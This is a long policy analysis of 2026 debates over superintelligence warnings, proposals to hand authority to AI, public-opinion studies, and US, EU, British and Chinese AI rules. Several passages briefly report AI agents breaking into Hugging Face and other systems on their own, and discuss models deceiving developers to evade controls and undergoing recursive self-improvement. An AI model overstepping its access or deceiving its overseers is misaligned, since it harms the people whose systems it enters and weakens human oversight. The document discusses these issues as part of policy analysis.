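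Wang doubted that people could control an AI that improved itself without limits or was 1,000 times smarter than they are. He criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thought the whole industry would probably have to change course, which sounds different from Zuckerberg's position in September that each company should look after its own safety.

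Wang did not say what the industry should change. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had neither promised that Meta would slow down nor asked the government to intervene. The next day Wang defended Meta's record in a post that ETV Bharat reprinted in *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg wanted every AI lab to use the "vast majority" of its computing power to serve people rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement. That would be a loose limit for a growing company. If Meta doubled its computing power and cut the share for self-improvement from 40% to 20%, self-improvement would get as much computing power as before.

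In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should eventually hand some authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that if self-driving cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive less. By the same reasoning, if AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control looks irrational or even unethical.

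Mills linked this view to Amodei by citing his public remarks. In February he told the New York Times that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Mills also cited an old slide that came out in a lawsuit and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But she noted that Amodei had also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even where they would make worse decisions.

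Amodei denied the same day that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and Axios stood by its report. He said Axios had confused letting AI do a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug, with letting AI govern people. He compared government by AI to old arguments for autocracy, and said faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he said Anthropic doesn't expect Claude to be able to build new frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human agency while selling much the same automation as Anthropic.

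Amodei's distinction is reasonable. A hospital that lets AI choose drug doses has automated a task. If AI decided how much public money the hospital received, and voters couldn't overrule it, the AI would hold political power. But automating enough tasks can make the two hard to tell apart, because officials who can't follow an AI system's reasons may approve whatever it recommends. Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar, and told an interviewer that in five to 20 years people may "have no idea what is happening anymore". Neither Amodei nor Altman has said how much an official must understand before their approval counts as human control.

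The remarks Mills collected show that Amodei expects AI to make many particular decisions, but not that he wants people to lose the right to overrule it. His 2024 sketch of an economy comes closest to suggesting this, because deciding who gets what is a political choice. However, he presented it as one possibility and said AI could base the distribution on human values.

The claim about Anthropic's employees rests on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how common the view is. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that other Anthropic leaders have supported a handover much more explicitly. It also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety support one. An anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff would be better evidence.

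Politicians reacted within days. Bernie Sanders and Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's post by renewing their calls for a ban on superintelligence. Maryland governor Wes Moore, a possible 2028 presidential candidate, told Axios that in the Book of Genesis God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions, because they feared it would feed a public backlash.

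### What the disputes changed

Each dispute had competing explanations for what followed:

| Dispute | What happened afterwards | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Wiener amended the bill, and Newsom vetoed it | Little else explains the amendments that Anthropic asked for; lobbying and the state's economy could explain the veto |
| Statements of July 2026 | Anthropic said it had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and Altman talked to the White House about pacing | The AI break-ins and Kimi K3 made news at the same time |
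| September essay, 2026 | OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | OpenAI already supported independent assessment and needed to restore trust |
| Handover dispute, November 2026 | Amodei clarified his position, and politicians repeated their demands | Sanders and Ansari already wanted a ban |

The disputes shaped the debate most clearly when a leader named something specific. Few people were discussing embedded evaluators before Amodei's essay, but within a week most heads of large AI companies had been asked about slowing down, and several had a view on inspectors. None of the disputes made a company accept a very burdensome rule.

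Politicians also seem to get useful quotations from a quarrel more often than they change their minds because of it. Sanders, for example, had introduced his bill two months before Wang's post. Newsom is the most likely exception, because he had not taken a side on SB 1047 before it reached him, and some respected people were urging him to sign it while others were urging him to veto it.

### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

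Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

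The researchers randomly sorted people into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI causing a catastrophe, another about harms such as bias and lost jobs, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

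Reading about catastrophe made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause one. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were mixed:

- **Can AI cause them?** The rating rose by 0.18 points out of 5 in the first experiment, which is the opposite of distraction. The third experiment found a smaller rise that could easily be chance.
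- **How much would they matter?** The rating fell by 0.42 points on a scale from 1 to 10 in the second experiment. In the third, which was larger, it rose by a negligible 0.11.
- **How likely are they?** The rating rose by 0.36 points out of 10 in the second experiment, but this could be chance, and the third found almost no change.

The fall of 0.42 points is the only real sign of distraction. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests at the usual 5% level, about three or four would look significant by luck alone. After they corrected for this, the fall was just short of significant. Luck is a good explanation, since the fall did not reappear in the larger experiment.

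All groups, including people who had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. So the experiments are fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make readers forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of alarming coverage, because people answered straight after reading. The fourth group read nothing, so part of any effect could come from reading anything about AI.

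### Does it matter who gives the warning?

An ideal experiment would show people the same warning about superintelligence and change only the name attached to it. The closest available one is about the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four read a short text about AI's effect on the environment, which was either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. People then rated that effect from −100 to 100:

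| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Each number is the difference between the average for people who read that text and the average for people who read nothing. Changing the message from positive to negative moved opinion by about 50 points, while changing the messenger moved it by about two at most. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, whether people preferred an AI-enabled fridge.

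This suggests that the content of a warning matters more than its source. But scientists and journalists are both fairly neutral messengers, because neither profits directly if people believe them, while Amodei or Huang might. Readers might react differently to someone with billions of dollars at stake.

In an informal American survey, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found that, of the arguments it tested, the one from expert opinion was the least effective at persuading people that AI was dangerous. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand were the most effective. This counts against campaigns built around famous signatures, though a different sample or wording could easily change the order.

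Focus groups run by the polling firm Engagious (2026) in August 2026 gave a similar hint. The first script mentioned Musk, Altman and Amodei, and participants regarded the danger as conjecture. For the next round, Engagious replaced the three men with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Participants, most of whom had not heard of the attack, found this much more persuasive, and many were horrified. But Engagious changed the message and the messengers together, so we can't tell which change mattered. The account might have been just as persuasive if Altman had given it.

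People's views can change much more after they hear an argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a 2026 study of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about AI and extinction. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. The study had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public. Even before the event, their median estimate was far higher than Hinton's 10% to 20%.

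Convincing people of a danger may not make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six subjects, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The test only ranks the messages against one another, so coming last doesn't mean a message had no effect. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they ran the test in October 2025, before the Hugging Face attack made loss of control easier to picture.

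Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that concrete tragedies interest the public more than expert warnings, but this is only a correlation.

### What polls can show

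The wording of a question can reverse the result of a poll. Before Newsom's veto, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that SB 1047 would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. In that poll, 70% were in favour and 13% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people that it would create a new agency and could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars for disobeying state bureaucrats. In that poll, 28% were in favour and 46% against. The Chamber's description was more misleading, because few small start-ups spend $100 million on training a model. Both results mostly show how people react to a description of a bill they barely know.

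The AI Policy Institute made more effort to be fair in its 2026 poll, *The AI Safety Majority*. It usually asked people to choose between two policies after showing them the strongest objection to each, and it tried several wordings for some questions. In June, voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, however the institute framed the choice. This result supports Amodei's case more than Huang's or Sanders's.

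The institute also found negligible differences between the parties. The poll's margin of error was 4.2 percentage points, which corresponds to a simple random sample of about 540 people. If half were Democrats and half Republicans, a gap of up to about eight points could be due to chance, so the poll rules out a huge partisan divide on AI but not a moderate one.

The Institute for Family Studies' *the artificial politics of artificial intelligence* asked American voters whether they agreed with quotations from well-known people. Pope Leo XIV's got the most agreement, with 60% agreeing that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Republican senator Josh Hawley got 44% for a statement that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", and Marc Andreessen's quotation got the least agreement. Each man's statement was different, and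 a call for moral discernment is hard to disagree with whoever makes it, so these results don't show that voters trust the pope more than Andreessen.

Other polls suggest that much of the public's hostility to AI has little to do with superintelligence. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey earlier in 2026, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and 77% worried that AI data centres would raise electricity costs, according to Castro. People can hold both views without having heard warnings from AI leaders such as Amodei. Politicians may still find it useful to talk about superintelligence, since voters who dislike AI for other reasons may welcome a law meant to address it.

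A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to seriously harm humanity if companies developed it "without proper safeguards". That condition makes the statement easier to agree with, and the poll doesn't show whether people expect the safeguards to exist. It can serve as a baseline for the quarrels of 2026 only if a pollster asks the same question again. Even then, the Hugging Face attack happened in between, so a rise in worry could be a response to what the agents did rather than to anything a company head said about it.

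## What have governments done?

Dario Amodei wants a US law that would let regulators block a dangerous model. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The federal government had a voluntary testing programme and an accord that no court could enforce. Some states had passed disclosure laws. The European Union had gone further, but its powers apply mainly once a company puts a model on the market.

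### Trump rejects a slowdown

Donald Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that unnamed "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He acknowledged that AI needs some regulation but gave no details, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

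Trump also called AI leaders' warnings a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks instead thought Amodei wanted rules that would hobble newer rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. These criticisms undermine each other, because the same rules are unlikely to both ruin the frontier companies and protect them from competition.

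Sacks told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". OpenAI did pause training a week later, but his advice doesn't address companies that aren't scared of their models.

Trump has a better point when he says the government already has power over these companies. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline, which shows that officials can stop a model without a new law. LawAI, a legal research group, calls it a serious problem for the government to rely on powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process. Amodei's plan would give officials a similar power but make them follow a defined procedure.

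### Voluntary testing before release

Trump signed his main order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had alarmed Washington in April by announcing that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws. The order therefore deals mostly with hacking. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a classified test of hacking ability that officials would use to identify "covered frontier models".

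A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Those partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure, which would then have time to fix their software before criminals could use the model.

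The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer less or nothing. Officials who found a serious danger could warn the company but could not use the order to delay the release, because the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval. Voluntary testing predates the order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already submitted models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

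### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a one-page accord with six technology executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

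Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They would cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team would check that the controls work and get problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls.
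4. A committee of independent board members would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company acts on them.

Unlike the June order, these terms apply during training and cover dangers besides hacking. But the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor or standard way to test a model. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, who would report to the company's own board. The auditor might visit only once a year, unlike the embedded evaluators Amodei wants.

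Huang signed even though he says the industry needs no new rules, which suggests that the accord requires little. InfoCom reported that Amodei also welcomed it but still wants binding rules. The signatories left open the possibility that lawmakers would one day make some of the measures compulsory.

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. An official document might now call a mail-sorting program "Super Intelligence", so voters could mistake a bill to ban superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

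### What the states require

State laws are the main binding rules on AI safety in the United States. California and New York regulate the largest frontier developers, while two Illinois laws deal with particular uses of AI:

| Law | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, incident reports (usually within 15 days) and protection for whistleblowers | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
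| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety plan, and incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces the law | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, employment | Employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and must not use AI that discriminates | The Department of Human Rights | Remedies such as damages and back pay | January 1, 2026 |
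| Illinois, therapy | Nobody may offer therapy by AI in place of a licensed professional | The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Up to $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |

Neither California nor New York can use these laws to stop a release, and neither requires an outside audit. The fines are tiny for a frontier company. Anthropic takes in about $17 billion a quarter, or $1 million roughly every eight minutes. The laws may still work through publicity, because if a company breaks its own published safety plan, prosecutors, customers and journalists can point to the specific commitment it broke.

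The definition of an incident matters more than the fine. Under California's law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the attack did not meet that condition. A clearer law would require companies to report any break-in by their agents.

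### The fight over preemption

Trump and much of the industry want one national standard instead of different laws in each state. Overriding state laws with national law, known as preemption, normally requires an act of Congress. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

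Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without a new statute. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's.

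Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit can pressure a state before any judge rules. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although Colorado's governor and its technology firms had wanted to soften the law since it passed.

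The industry's best argument is that state laws can contradict each other. Matt Schruers of CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, gives the example of laws that make a website verify its users' ages while restricting the personal data it can keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its estimate that preempting state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing, because about 94% of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA assumes will come from faster use of AI.

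The dispute does not follow party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, opposes a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". On November 22, governors from both parties proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division makes sense for frontier models, because a company can train a model in one state and sell it in all of them. But the case for states staying out of frontier safety is weaker while Congress has no law of its own.

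The main bill in this dispute is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In its original form, it would bar states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought an early draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

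On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a different version, in which the federal rules would be only a minimum standard. For example, if Congress required companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, New York could still require a report within 24 hours, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one. If Congress instead barred states from setting stricter rules, New York could not require the 24-hour report. A minimum standard is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and looser in another, because someone has to decide which law protects people more.

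Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. They add that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

### Europe and Britain

The European Commission has the power to block models on the European market, and Amodei wants American regulators to have the same power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later.

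The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a developer to fix it. If that fails, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. At Anthropic's recent revenue rate of $68 billion a year, 3% is about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

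The EU's law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have had little power over the Hugging Face attack. An accompanying code of practice partly fills this gap by asking companies to assess risks throughout a model's life. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused.

Britain relies mainly on expertise. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, and depends on the companies' cooperation to do so. The institute can find faults that a less skilled regulator would miss, but it cannot order a company to fix them. In 2024, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models.

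### Beijing and the talks with Washington

China requires companies to get official clearance before they offer many AI services to the public. Since August 2023, a service that can influence public opinion has needed a security assessment and government registration. Officials use this system largely to control what chatbots say about politics. It lets them block a release, but it was not designed to test whether a model might escape its makers' control.

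China has asked for cooperation on AI and wider access to the technology. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's position fits badly with Amodei's plan, which would ask China to slow down while denying it advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as a request to accept second place. Trump claimed, without offering evidence, that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

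Amodei expects agreement to be difficult and ranks possible deals by how hard they would be to reach. According to ABC News, he thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A deal to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why a rival might accept a limit, but it doesn't explain how inspectors would check compliance.

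Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, took a smaller step in September 2026. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, their governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, US officials could use the channel to quickly explain that it was not a government attack, which could prevent a dangerous mistake. The channel would not limit what AI systems either country trains.

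The US has both loosened and tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. On November 16 it issued a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. Lau and colleagues report that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, both support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These restrictions are much more likely to pass than most safety rules because many people who want to beat China also support them.

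### What exists by December 2026

| Measure | Voluntary or binding | What outsiders learn | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 executive order | Voluntary | Officials see a model early if its developer agrees | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor reports to the company's board | None |
| California and New York laws | Binding; New York's from January 2027 | Published safety plans, and incident reports to the state | None |
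| US export controls | Binding | Licence applications | Officials can stop sales of chips, and took Anthropic's models offline in June |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Documents, test results and serious incidents | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Results of its own tests | None |
| China's rules on public AI services | Binding | Security assessments and registration | Officials can refuse a public release |
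| US–China dialogue | Voluntary | Warnings about incidents | None |

None of these measures limits how fast a company can improve its models. They also don't require embedded evaluators, so those depend on promises from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Whose words changed a text?

Prominent figures have most clearly influenced a binding AI safety law in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom consulted a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. State senator Scott Wiener then amended SB 53 to follow the recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. New York later rewrote its bill to resemble California's law. Li had opposed SB 1047, which was stricter, and the law she helped shape relies on disclosure instead of audits.

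Yoshua Bengio also had influence in Europe. He was one of the experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety, so he could put his concerns about loss of control directly into the text.

People who wanted lighter rules probably influenced Trump's June order. The early-access period was 90 days in earlier drafts and 30 days in the final version, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other industry leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The timing suggests that they influenced the order, but doesn't show that they asked for the cut to 30 days.

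According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led her to support a bill with Obernolte. Her account concerns hacking abilities that banks and governments could soon face.

Amodei's essays are much harder to connect to a specific government text. He called for outside evaluators on September 12, and the White House accord included them 17 days later. But OpenAI had also called for independent assessments, and the summer's attacks probably did more to prompt the clause about models breaking into other systems. Trahan released her rules on self-improvement 11 days before Amodei published his November plan, so that essay cannot have inspired them. His September essay might have, but no public document shows that it did, or that Geoffrey Hinton's warnings or the 2023 extinction statement led to a regulator getting a particular power.

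### What the midterms changed

From January 3, 2027, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. They will decide which bills get a vote and can force companies to hand over documents. Passing a law is harder:

- **To end a filibuster**, the delaying tactic that blocks most Senate bills, they need 60 votes and so at least four Republicans.
- **To override a veto**, they need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

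These figures depend on every Democrat agreeing, but National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats are divided over licences, liability and taxes. After the election, Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate, avoided a question about abolishing the filibuster.

Schumer's office has promised comprehensive AI legislation and called it a top priority, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). But the three priorities Schumer named the day after the election were the cost of living, corruption and checking Trump, according to Murray and Miranda's *After landslide win, Democrats now pressed to deliver on promises*. *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (ABC News, 2026) reports that House leaders have put healthcare and ending the war with Iran first. Jeffries, the likely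 next Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders oppose one because they would lose authority to it.

Other Democrats have made more specific proposals. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan has also drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. It would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in more directly than California's reporting rule does, since a person who broke into the company's servers would be committing a crime.

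Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may be willing to cooperate after losing so badly. Trump might sign a narrow bill, because he has accepted the need for some rules, but a law that let officials block models would contradict his June order.

Democrats could add AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the defence budget, so that he would have to accept the rules or reject the whole bill. He might still veto it, as he did the defence bill in December 2020, partly over a dispute about technology companies' legal protections. Congress overrode that veto, but with far more Republican support than an AI bill is likely to get today.

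Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January they can back such requests with subpoenas, so outsiders may learn more about AI accidents even if Congress passes no new law.

A deadlock in Washington would also leave the state laws in place, because Trump needs a Democratic Congress to agree to the preemption he wants. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so other states may copy California and New York before Congress acts.
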